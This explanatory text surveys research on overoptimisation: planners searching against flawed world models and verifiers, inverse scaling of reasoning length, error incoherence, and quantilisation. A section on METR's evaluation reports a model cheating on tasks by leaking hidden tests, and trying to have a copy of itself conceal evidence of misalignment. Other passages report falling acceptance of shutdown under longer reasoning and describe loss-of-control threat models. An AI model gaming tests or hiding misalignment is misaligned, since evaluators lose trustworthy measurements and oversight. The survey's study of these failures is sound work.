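The predictor trained on human labels was the worst one to search against, even though it agreed with 97% of the held-out comparisons, the best result of any predictor in the study. Most of those comparisons were easy, so the usual accuracy test didn't reveal the problem. Bakshi and Bose traced the failure to 55 pairs that the human labeler couldn't tell apart. A planner choosing among similar plans depends on close comparisons like these.

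Search against a learned predictor sometimes helps. On the window-opening task, it raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392, regardless of the number of labels. Planning can also work with a learned world model. When Bakshi and Bose replaced the exact physics with an ensemble of five learned models, the planner with the true reward scored 1,013 on the drawer task, compared with 898 for the copied policy. With the learned reward, however, harder search still lowered the return from 842 to 650.

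### Retraining on the states that the planner visits

If a planner's choices lead to states where the model is wrong, developers can run the planner in the real environment, record what happens in those states and train the model on the new data. Ha and Schmidhuber recommended repeating this cycle for difficult tasks, although one round was enough for theirs.

Bakshi and Bose tried the same idea with reward labels. They trained a predictor on 250 labelled pairs, ran the planner against it and labelled 250 more pairs from the planner's trajectories. With the same total of 500 labels, the drawer return under hard search rose from 504 to 834. Adding the disagreement penalty raised it to 975, about as high as with 2,000 ordinary labels and above the copied policy's 898. This helped more than any other remedy they tested.

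But the flawed planner has to act in the real environment to reveal its mistakes, which is slow and could be dangerous with a physical robot. Retraining can also leave some errors in place. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trained a planner through a fixed world model, so the planner could learn to exploit the model's errors. Dyna finetuning reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

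### More search in Go and Atari games

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) shows how well a learned model can support search. It describes MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that runs a Monte-Carlo tree search on the predictions of a learned model. The model predicts only what the search uses: the reward, the likely winner or future score, and which moves are worth considering. The researchers didn't train it to predict what the board or screen would look like, and they didn't give MuZero the rules for use in its search.

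MuZero trained on Go with searches of about 0.1 seconds per move. In tests, its play kept improving as search time increased to 10 seconds, about a hundred times longer than in training. It matched AlphaZero, a similar program that searches with the exact rules instead of a learned model.

The researchers trained MuZero on 57 Atari video games with 50 simulations per search. Performance rose slightly as searches grew to about 100 simulations, then levelled off and fell slightly in much longer searches. They suggested that the model was less accurate for Atari than for Go. Longer searches may also have had less to add in Atari, because MuZero already played well with a single simulation, which means choosing moves without any lookahead.

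During training, MuZero was repeatedly retrained on games it had played with its latest network, so its model was trained on the positions that its own search led to. On Atari, this took 20 billion frames of play, far more experience than most physical robots could gather.

### Larger searches with visual world models

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied larger models used to plan from camera images in *Search or Scoring?*. These models predict a compressed description of the image that a plan would lead to, and the planner scores each plan by how close this prediction is to an image of the goal. It samples 300 plans, keeps the ten best, samples new plans near those ten, and repeats.

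To tell search errors from model errors, the researchers scored a known solution to each task, much as translation researchers score a human reference. They counted a failure as a search error if the known solution scored higher than every plan they compared it with. They did this in four simulated environments. The table covers two of them, pushing a T-shaped block into place (PushT) and handling objects with an arm (Metaworld):

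| | PushT (96 tasks) | Metaworld (112 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Failures due to search error, DINO-WM | 29 of 34 | none |
| Failures due to search error, JEPA-WM | 23 of 28 | none |
| Tasks solved with four times more search, DINO-WM | 62 → 70 | 45 → 43 |
| Tasks solved with four times more search, JEPA-WM | 68 → 70 | 27 → 34 |

The larger search helped DINO-WM on PushT, as the diagnosis suggested. On Metaworld, it found plans with better scores for 108 of the 112 tasks, but DINO-WM solved slightly fewer of them. JEPA-WM's gain on Metaworld could be due to chance.

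The scoring rule itself was sound on Metaworld. When Jia and colleagues applied it to images of the plans' real outcomes, it ranked a successful plan above a failed one 94% of the time, but with predicted images it did so only 54% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The planner did better without the model. Averaging the 30 most relevant demonstrations and carrying out the result solved 127 of 168 new Metaworld tasks, compared with at most 87 when the model chose among demonstrations. Averaging requires a large collection of demonstrations and knowledge of where the robot's hand should end up, and it solved only 44 of 96 tasks on PushT, where the path has to be precise.

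Jia and colleagues then made the model worse by storing the numbers in DINO-WM's predictor less precisely, and left the planner unchanged. The planner, which began its search from demonstrations, solved 86 of 96 new PushT tasks at full precision, 57 at 6 bits and 6 at 4 bits. In a separate set of tasks, most failures changed from search errors to model errors.

*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) found a larger benefit from search. On PushT, widening the search without changing the score raised the success rate of a single plan from 12.5% to 67.4%. With the small search budget, replanning during the task raised success from 12.5% to 36.1%, since each new plan starts from the real state, which removes the accumulated error. But when the total amount of search was equal, one plan made with a wide search succeeded in 70 of 144 attempts, compared with 52 for repeated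 planning.

Planners can also use video-generation models. *World-in-World* (2025) tested such models on four kinds of task and found that more computation at inference time improved their results. It also found large gaps between how good the videos looked and how well the agent performed, so visual realism is a poor guide to how much a planner can safely search.

### Choosing among a robot's proposed actions

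Some robots use a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers can apply best-of-n to this model by having a verifier choose among short action sequences. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the verifier predicts the results of those actions wrongly.

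The verifier was a physics simulator with deliberate errors, which stood in for a flawed world model. One version misplaced objects by about 10 cm, another made the simulated arm respond too weakly to commands, and a third made it respond too strongly. The verifier looked five control steps ahead and gave equal weight to safety and progress. The simulated robot faced 60 cases, with ten attempts at each. Safe completion means finishing the task without breaking a safety rule, such as the rule against touching a simulated human hand.

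| Cases | Verifier | n | Safe completion | Attempts with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 | Exact simulator | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| All 60 | Flawed, three types pooled | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
| Hardest tasks near people | Arm responds too strongly | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Easiest obstacle tasks | Arm responds too strongly | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% |

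Adding candidates still helped on average. With the flawed verifiers, about half of the gain in safe completion remained, but only a fifth of the reduction in violations did.

Khattar and colleagues chose the groups with reversals after seeing the results, so these groups show that reversals can happen but not how common they are. The group near people had only 50 attempts at each n, so the fall from 82% to 70% is a difference of six attempts. With 18 attempts per case instead of ten, safe completion still fell, from 77% to 64%. The reversal in the obstacle group was weaker with more attempts.

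The drop near people isn't a clear case of overoptimisation either, because the average predicted score also fell between n = 30 and n = 75. The obstacle tasks with misplaced objects are a better example. Over the same range, the predicted score of the chosen actions rose from 0.182 to 0.202, while their score in the exact simulator fell from 0.0229 to 0.0217 and safe completion fell from 32% to 20%.

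The researchers also counted chosen actions that the verifier predicted to be safe but that broke a rule in the exact simulator. As n grew, the count across 40 of the cases rose from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm responded too weakly, and from 16 to 42 when it responded too strongly. A filter that rejects actions with a predicted violation wouldn't catch any of them.

Choosing at random among the candidates, with better odds for higher scores, recovered some of the loss. At n = 75 and with the best settings tested, it raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% with the weak arm and from 47.8% to 52.2% with the strong one, but only from 44.5% to 45.8% with misplaced objects. Both arm results are slightly above the 49.8% achieved by always taking the top-scoring candidate under the exact simulator. The difference may be chance, but the score is an imperfect guide even with exact physics,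 because it covers only the next five control steps.

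## Longer reasoning and incoherent errors in language models

A language model can also use extra computation without a verifier or reward model. Reasoning models write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers can let the chain run to thousands of tokens. The same network generates an approach, checks it and determines when to stop.

It is debatable whether these failures are Goodhart effects, because no explicit score selects the answer. The model's internal judgement of which step looks promising may act as a hidden score, but none of the experiments below measured such a score, so they can't show overoptimisation.

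They are still relevant to the question of what happens when a rough heuristic gets more computation. Using every number in the question, for example, is a good habit for school mathematics problems, but a model that reasons for longer has more chances to apply that habit to a question full of irrelevant numbers.

### Tasks where longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks that show inverse scaling, meaning that accuracy falls as the reasoning gets longer. They didn't find it on standard arithmetic benchmarks such as GSM8K, so they put together their own tests:

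| Task | What the model has to do | What could mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Say how many fruits someone has, given an apple and an orange | One to five irrelevant statements about probability, or pieces of program code |
| Disguised paradoxes | Answer a trivial question | Wording that resembles a famous puzzle |
| Grade prediction | Predict a student's grade from their habits | Habits that have little to do with grades |
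| Zebra puzzles | Work out from a list of clues who has which property | Distracting clues, in all but the largest puzzles |

The researchers tested nine reasoning models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1, and compared shorter and longer reasoning in two ways. In the controlled tests, they requested different amounts of reasoning, either with phrases such as "think harder" and a token limit or with the low, medium and high settings of OpenAI's models. The models wrote more when asked for more, though the length only loosely matched the request. In the natural tests, the prompt didn't mention length. The researchers drew five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy at each rank.

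The controlled tests are better evidence that length itself does harm, since in the natural tests an answer may be long because the model had already gone wrong.

On the counting questions, where the answer was always 2, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when the distractors were mathematical and to about 80% when they were code. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell much further with five mathematical distractors, from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest, but only in the natural tests. OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable with mathematical distractors. With code distractors, its accuracy started lower but rose with longer reasoning in the controlled tests.

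In their written reasoning, models often reached the simple answer and then went back to the distractors, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt. They failed differently on the disguised paradoxes. One question mentions a room of people with a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, and asks how many rooms there are. Models recognised the birthday paradox and tried to apply its solution. Adding irrelevant material made o3 more accurate here, probably because it made the famous puzzle harder to recognise.

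Study time was the best predictor of grades in the data, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its grade predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and they became less accurate. Results for other models were mixed, and Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, became more accurate.

The two kinds of test need separate treatment because they gave different results on the zebra puzzles. In the natural tests, all three models named above were less accurate in their longer answers, where they tried many hypotheses and questioned sound deductions. When the researchers set the budget, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered. Some of the decline in the natural tests therefore probably happened because the model got lost and wrote more as a result.

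Gema and colleagues also used 15 sets of questions about attitudes relevant to AI safety. With longer reasoning, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's share rose from 72% to 76%. Most of the other sets showed flat or noisy trends. These are answers to a questionnaire, and the model's output often included doubts about whether its stated preference was real, so they are weak evidence about what it would do.

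### Bias, variance and incoherence

Accuracy shows how often a model is wrong but not whether it makes the same mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by asking the same model the same question many times and splitting its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much individual answers differ from that average. Incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance, added up over all questions:

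$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

Suppose two models repeatedly answer a set of multiple-choice questions with four options, and each is right half the time. Model A gets the same half of the questions right every time and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the others. Model B has a 50% chance of being right on every question and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random.

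The error calculation represents each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. The squared distance from the correct answer is then 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so both models have an average error of 1. Model B's average answer has 1/2 for the correct option and 1/6 for each wrong one, so its squared bias is $(1/2)^2 + 3 \times (1/6)^2 = 1/3$.

| | Model A | Model B |
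|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Error | 1 | 1 |
| Squared bias | 1 | 1/3 |
| Variance | 0 | 2/3 |
| Incoherence | 0% | 67% |

Asking each question many times and taking the most common answer gives the right answer almost every time with Model B, but does not help with Model A. Hägele and colleagues confirmed part of this with OpenAI's o4-mini. Averaging several of its answers divided the variance by the number of answers and left the bias unchanged.

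The main results on multiple-choice questions use a KL-divergence version of the measure, and other versions gave similar results. In every version, bias includes any consistent error, so a model that always misreads a question in the same way has high bias even if nothing is wrong with its goals.

### Errors vary more in longer answers

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU (general knowledge) and SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and automated tests check the result.

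They first sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. For every model and task, incoherence rose with the length of reasoning, or with the number of actions on SWE-bench. On GPQA, it rose at nearly the same rate in Qwen3 models of every size, although the larger ones were more accurate.

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so this comparison can't separate length from difficulty. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers were substantially more incoherent but about as accurate as the shorter ones, so discarding them would have done little to improve accuracy.

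The split removes differences between questions, but length may still not be the cause. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) suggests that, for many questions, a short plausible argument may support only one or two of the options, while a longer one can be found for any of them. Long answers would then disagree with each other more than short ones, whether or not a model wrote them.

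Another experiment in the paper is more informative because it varied reasoning length directly. With larger reasoning budgets on GPQA, accuracy rose and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If longer chains made errors less consistent, incoherence should have risen. Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger budget also leads to more backtracking and correction, which could hide a harmful effect of length. An unusually long answer may also be a sign that the model's early attempts conflicted. The evidence that length is a marker of inconsistent errors is stronger than the evidence that it causes them.

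### Model size and the synthetic optimiser

The results on model size are less clear. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors in every group of questions. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, while on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose, though the data there were very noisy.

The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that looks for the lowest point of a function. The function was bowl-shaped but curved much more steeply in some directions than in others. From any starting point, the optimiser took fixed-length steps in the direction of steepest descent. Networks of several sizes learned to predict the next step from the current position, with both written as digits.

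Each network then followed its own predictions from new starting points. Larger networks ended closer to the minimum, but bias fell faster than variance as network size increased, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. Incoherence also rose with the number of steps, although it levelled off earlier in small networks that had stopped making progress. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the correct target faster than they learned to follow a long path to it reliably.

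They take these results as evidence that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objected that the experiments can't support this, because the small networks' high bias came from a lack of ability, which is different from having a wrong goal. He also argued that the word "incoherence" is misleading, since a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as almost completely incoherent even though it hardly ever makes an error.

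RobertM accepted that incoherence increases with task length but thought the paper's abstract emphasised the wrong results on model size. He wrote that larger models were equally or less incoherent in most experiments. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, replied that incoherence had clearly risen with intelligence in two of three settings. These were the synthetic optimiser and a survey in which people ranked the intelligence and coherence of AI models, animals, humans and organisations, which measured opinions rather than errors.

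Someone replying on the paper's behalf agreed that the name had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead, and accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. Hägele and colleagues have since changed their online summary to describe the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent.

Sohl-Dickstein still defended the general approach. He expects measured trends in the types of error to predict the behaviour of very capable systems better than thought experiments do. He also argued that a model whose errors are mostly variance is safer, because any unintended goal it pursued would differ between runs. He made an exception for models whose training rewards the wrong goal.

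### Search agents that mishandle evidence

A search agent answers a question by querying the web, reading pages and keeping track of possible answers, often over dozens of steps. For *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 failed runs by eight open-weight models on difficult research questions. With help from a language model, they identified the step where each run went wrong and the main cause.

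Only 22.8% of the runs failed because the agent never looked for or opened a key piece of evidence. The most common cause of failure, at 27.2%, was poor handling of candidate answers, such as settling early on one that fitted only some of the clues. In another 19.1%, the agent accepted an answer that broke a condition stated in the question. In a quarter of failed runs, the correct answer appeared word for word in the text the agent had retrieved. After the decisive error, agents made an average of 16.7 more searches and page visits.

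The eight agents' median number of searches and page visits per failed run ranged from 5 to 75. Missing evidence caused 29% to 33% of failures among the agents that explored least and 16% to 19% among those that explored most. In the latter group, mishandled candidates and neglected conditions together caused more than half of the failures. Liang and colleagues conclude that giving an agent more search is "self-limiting", because beyond some point the difficulty is keeping track of evidence rather than finding it.

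These figures are shares of failures, so they don't show that more exploration causes more mishandling. Suppose one agent fails on 60 of 100 questions, 18 of them for lack of evidence. Another agent explores more and fails on 40, 7 of them for lack of evidence. The share of failures with other causes rises from 70% to about 83%, but their number falls from 42 to 33. The comparison is also between eight different models, not different budgets for the same model.

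The team then tried to rescue failed runs by two agents on a new set of questions. They either started the run again from the beginning or resumed it at the step that their auditing system had identified as the decisive error. The table shows how many failed runs then reached the correct answer:

| | Kimi-K2.6 (213 failed runs) | Quest-35B (300 failed runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Start again | 20 | 15 |
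| Resume with a general reminder to reconsider | 12 | 14 |
| Resume with a specific correction | 37 | 31 |

Liang and colleagues suggest that a resumed run remains tied to its earlier faulty reasoning, and that starting afresh avoids this. The difference between 20 and 12 could be chance, and Quest-35B showed almost no difference. The benefit of a specific correction is clearer, but the auditing system used another model, GPT-5.5, and had the information that every run had failed, which an agent wouldn't have while working.

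### When longer reasoning helps

A simple model shows how the same extra reasoning can help on one task and do harm on another. Suppose that in each round of reasoning, the model corrects a wrong answer with probability $f$ and abandons a right one with probability $s$. If its accuracy is $a_0$ at the start, then after $n$ rounds it is

$$a_n = L + (a_0 - L)(1-f-s)^n, \qquad L = \frac{f}{f+s}$$

With $f = 10\%$ and $s = 2\%$, accuracy moves towards a limit $L$ of 83%. On a hard task where the model starts at 40%, ten rounds raise accuracy to 71%. On an easy task where the model starts at 99%, ten rounds lower accuracy to 88%.

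This fits much of the evidence. GPQA questions are hard enough that a first attempt is often wrong, and larger budgets raised accuracy. The counting questions are so easy that Claude Opus 4 had almost nothing to gain from reconsidering. The chance of abandoning a right answer also depends on what is in the prompt. Distractors probably raise it, which may be why o3 improved with a larger budget on the largest zebra puzzles, the only ones without distracting clues.

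Examples with known answers can lower that chance. When Gema and colleagues included 8 or 16 other students with their actual grades in the prompt, Claude Opus 4's predictions stayed closely correlated with study time however long it reasoned. The models compared each new student with the most similar examples, which let them check their predictions against something outside their own reasoning.

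Longer reasoning made o3 better and Claude Opus 4 worse at the same counting questions with code, so difficulty and distractors don't explain everything. Training probably accounts for some of these differences. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about sound recordings. Its accuracy fell sharply when it reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded the quality of the reasoning as well as the final answer, longer reasoning improved accuracy up to a point. The most accurate version, at 77.1%, also learned to avoid unnecessary reasoning, and its chains of reasoning were only about 35 to 40 tokens long.

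## When one component of an AI system grows stronger than another

A reasoning model uses one network both to propose steps and to check them. Many other AI systems divide this work among separate components, such as a planner, a world model and a verifier. Developers can upgrade one component without changing the others, and a combination that worked well may then fail even though no component got worse.

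*Robustness to Scale* (Garrabrant, 2018) gave AI researchers a vocabulary for this. It proposes that any design for a safe AI system should keep working, or at least fail gracefully, when the system's capabilities change, and it describes three ways they can change.

A design is robust to scaling up if it doesn't rely on the system being weak. One way to check is to ask what would happen if the system fully maximised its objective. For example, developers might add restrictions so that the easiest way to reach a goal has a side effect they want. A more capable system may find a way around the restrictions and reach the goal without the side effect.

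A design is robust to scaling down if it doesn't rely on the system being strong. Garrabrant's example is a system that predicts people and takes only actions the predicted people would approve of. This works as intended if the predictions are perfect, but otherwise errors can multiply as the system stacks many predicted people together, until it is optimising for a seemingly random goal. Suppose the system makes a chain of 100 predictions, each based on the one before, and a single mistake sends the rest off course. The whole chain is right 99% of the time if each prediction is right 99.99% of the time, but only 37% of the time if each is right 99% of the time.

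A design is robust to relative scale if it doesn't rely on its components being about equally strong. Garrabrant imagines one component that suggests plans and another that looks for problems in them. If the suggester becomes much stronger than the checker, it may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. The planners and robots described earlier failed in this way when they searched hard against a flawed world model.

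### Whether components stay matched

Two commenters on the post were less worried about relative scale. One wrote that developers often have strong empirical evidence about how capable their components are, and good theoretical reasons to expect them to stay close in capability. That commenter's own scheme assumed only that one more training update doesn't make a model much better. The other, adamShimi, saw no general reason to expect components to differ much in power, especially in adversarial training, where developers train two competing components by the same method.

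A reply to the first commenter raised the problem of asymmetric games, in which the two sides need different skills. Hiding a flaw in a computer program differs from finding one, and a network that learns both may improve faster at hiding. If skill at hiding grows by 5% per round of training and skill at finding by 4%, the ratio of hiding skill to finding skill grows by only about 1% per round, but after 100 rounds it is about 2.6 times its starting value. The first commenter agreed that asymmetric games are the interesting case and that such a weak assumption is rarely enough.

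Retraining kept MuZero's model matched to its search during training, but much longer searches afterwards made MuZero play slightly worse at Atari games. Changing a setting after training can therefore be enough to make one component stronger relative to another.

### Testing a component inside the search

A component's strength is harder to measure than the first commenter's argument suggests, because a standard test uses a fixed set of inputs, while a search favours inputs that the component overrates.

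*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example small enough to work through. A language model gives one of three answers to a question. The score is 60% true acceptability and 40% an irrelevant feature that the rare answer C has in abundance:

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
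| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

This score would do well in a standard test. Its correlation with acceptability is 0.88, and when two randomly drawn answers differ, it ranks them correctly 92% of the time. Using it for best-of-n gives these averages:

| Number of answers (n) | 1 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the chosen answer | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
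| Acceptability of the chosen answer | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.47 |

A developer who planned to use n = 4 and tested nothing larger would see only improvement. Tests at n = 10 and n = 20 would show that n = 4 is already at the peak and that the whole gain is gone by n = 20.

A more informative test is therefore to run the complete system at several search budgets, including some well above the planned one. At each budget, the developer measures the true quality of the chosen outputs with something the search hasn't optimised, such as human judges, an exact checker or a laboratory experiment. The developer can then see how far the planned budget is from the point where overoptimisation begins.

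Testing at two search budgets is not enough, because true quality can change direction as the search grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same four patterns that Yano and colleagues found for best-of-n. Developers should also look at results for separate groups of problems, not just the average, and they need many outputs at each budget to detect rare failures. If 300 chosen outputs contain no serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%.

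When a larger search would take too much compute, developers can weaken the checker instead and keep the search the same. Jia and colleagues did this by storing a world model's numbers less precisely. This method shows how sensitive the system is to a gap between its components, but the weakened checker may make different errors from those a stronger planner would find in the original.

No finite set of tests can guarantee how a system will behave at an untested search budget. The pathology in Pearl's board-splitting game ended abruptly, but a sudden change for the worse is just as conceivable, so developers would have to repeat the tests whenever they upgrade a component or raise the budget past the range they tested.

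### A task scorer that a model could exploit

These tests depend on a trustworthy measure of true quality, but the scorer that provides it can also be too weak for the system it measures. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

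On METR's software tasks, the model often cheated, meaning that it exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task forbade. In one case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

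| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given, as the value is far beyond the suite's reliable range |

Suppose, for example, that on 16-hour tasks a model solves 40% properly, cheats on 30% and fails 30%. Its success rate is 40% if evaluators count cheating as failure, 57% if they discard those attempts and 70% if they count them as successes. The time horizon is below 16 hours in the first case and above 16 hours in the other two. Discarding attempts also removes evidence, which left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

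METR considered none of the three values a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR's own tasks could not settle which figure was closer, so it relied on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors.

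A task scorer is useful as long as solving the task is the easiest way to pass. That is usually true for a model that can't find the hidden tests or work out how the scoring program runs. As models get better at exploring software, an unchanged scorer becomes weaker relative to them. They gain other ways to pass, so a high score is weaker evidence that they solved the task. This resembles adversarial Goodhart, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) predicts will appear at higher levels of optimisation power than the other variants.

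METR believes that the prompts in its agent software and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats, so capability isn't the only possible explanation. METR also didn't compare different search budgets, so its results show a scorer failing against a strong model but not how overoptimisation changes as search increases.

A model could also outgrow the method that detects its cheating. A cheat that METR misses counts as a success, so even the lowest estimate could be too high. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, since this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious problems. METR would be more worried if a future model appeared to misbehave much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already told METR about incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal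 evidence of misalignment.

### Can anyone predict the breaking point?

Developers who test larger budgets find the point where optimisation becomes harmful only by going past it. That is fine for a batch of mathematics answers, but not for a system that could do irreversible damage. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate this point in advance for general-purpose AI, so developers should limit how strongly they optimise such systems.

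A trained model falls short of its training objective for three reasons: the network can't represent the ideal function exactly, its training data are finite, and training stops before it finds the best available network. Each of these errors can only make the result worse, and in practice none of them is zero. The objective is also only a proxy for what the developers want.

The earlier results suggest that strong optimisation does harm when the gap between proxy and goal has a heavier tail than the goal itself. According to Maier and colleagues, developers can't know which tail is heavier because they can't write the goal as a formula. The researchers consider the harmful case a plausible default, since the gap can grow in every respect that the objective leaves out. In systems that act on their own, they expect this case to lead to loss of control, because a system can achieve almost any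 goal more easily if it keeps running, gains resources and resists correction.

The argument's weak step is inferring from the lack of a formula that we know nothing about the tails. People can often judge a single answer without a formula for what makes answers good. Yano and colleagues used labelled answers to estimate where accuracy would start to fall, and drug researchers have learned roughly where in a ranked list artefacts begin. But both groups could check individual candidates, and a sample of 5,000 candidates reveals very little about an error that occurs once in a million. The argument is much more convincing for a general assistant whose mistakes may take months to show, especially if training is still changing its outputs.

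Not knowing which case applies doesn't make the harmful one likely either. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical results cover only specific families of distributions. Their stronger reason is that an objective leaves many things out. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Neth, examines when such omissions cause harm. It uses a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which maximising a proxy drives everything the proxy omits to its lowest possible level.

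Suppose we value happiness $x$ and beauty $y$ equally, so that true value is $x + y$. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

The best possible outcome has $x = y \approx 3.32$, for a total of 6.64. A system that maximises happiness alone ends at $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$. If it started at 3 of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started at 2 of each, the total rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25. In the second case, a system that used up its spare resources before cutting beauty would have reached a total of 6 along the way. It would then have overoptimised, but the final total would still be higher than the starting one.

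Maximising a proxy can lead to the best outcome. If true value is $x + 2y$ and resources limit $x + y$ to at most 5, a system that maximises only $y$ reaches the highest possible total of 10, although $x$ drops to zero. Whether neglect does harm depends on how much the neglected things are worth and how low they can fall. With powerful AI systems they could fall very low, which supports some caution but doesn't establish that harm is the default.

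Maier and colleagues suggest stopping optimisation early to leave a safety margin, or limiting how complex a function the model can represent. Their own premise makes the margin hard to choose, because developers need some idea of where the breaking point is to know whether a limit is low enough. A cautious limit can still be sensible when a failure would be irreversible and the extra gain is small. But limiting the model could backfire if the network that judges the outputs is limited too. Gao and colleagues found that smaller reward models were easier to overoptimise, so developers would do better to restrict the search and keep the judging network as strong as possible.

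### Quantilisation

Quantilisation limits optimisation without anyone needing to know where the breaking point is. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the problem with a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

A quantiliser starts from a base distribution of ordinary actions, such as those people take. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$, with the same relative odds as in the base distribution. If the base distribution gives an action $a$ the probability $P(a)$, the quantiliser takes it with a probability $Q(a)$ of at most $P(a)/q$. For any harm $c(a)$ that is never negative, it follows that

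$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a P(a)\,c(a)$$

Expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times its ordinary level. This is the bound for best-of-n with $1/q$ in place of $n$, and it holds no matter how wrong the score is.

Suppose one ordinary trade in 100 million causes a crash that costs $1 billion, so the expected harm of an ordinary trade is $10. An automated trader predicts profits accurately but ignores crashes. Profits from ordinary trades are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1,000.

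| Trader picks at random from | Expected profit | Highest possible chance of a crash | Highest possible expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ordinary trades | $0 | 1 in 100 million | $10 |
| The top 10% | $1,755 | 1 in 10 million | $100 |
| The top 1% | $2,665 | 1 in 1 million | $1,000 |
| The top 0.1% | $3,367 | 1 in 100,000 | $10,000 |

If a trade that causes a crash has the highest predicted profit, a system that always takes the top-scoring trade will choose it. The quantiliser gets a good part of the available profit at a small fraction of that risk. Narrowing the selection from the top 1% to the top 0.1% adds about $700 in profit but up to $9,000 in expected harm, so here it makes sense to stop well short of the most selective setting.

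*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies a similar rule to an agent whose reward signal is sometimes wrong. The agent picks at random among the states where the observed reward reaches some threshold. If 100 states show a reward of at least 0.9, and five of them are corrupt and have a true reward of 0, the agent's average true reward is at least 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. An agent that picks the state with the highest observed reward could choose a corrupt one and get a true reward of 0. The rule fails if the threshold is so high that only corrupt states reach it.

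The bound applies to each choice separately, so risk builds up over repeated choices. A trader that picks from the top 1% a million times could have up to a 63% chance of causing at least one crash. Similarly, a system that picks each of ten steps in a plan from the top 10% can make a particular harmful sequence up to $10^{10}$ times as likely as in ordinary behaviour. Picking whole plans from the top 10% limits that factor to 10, but requires a base distribution over whole plans.

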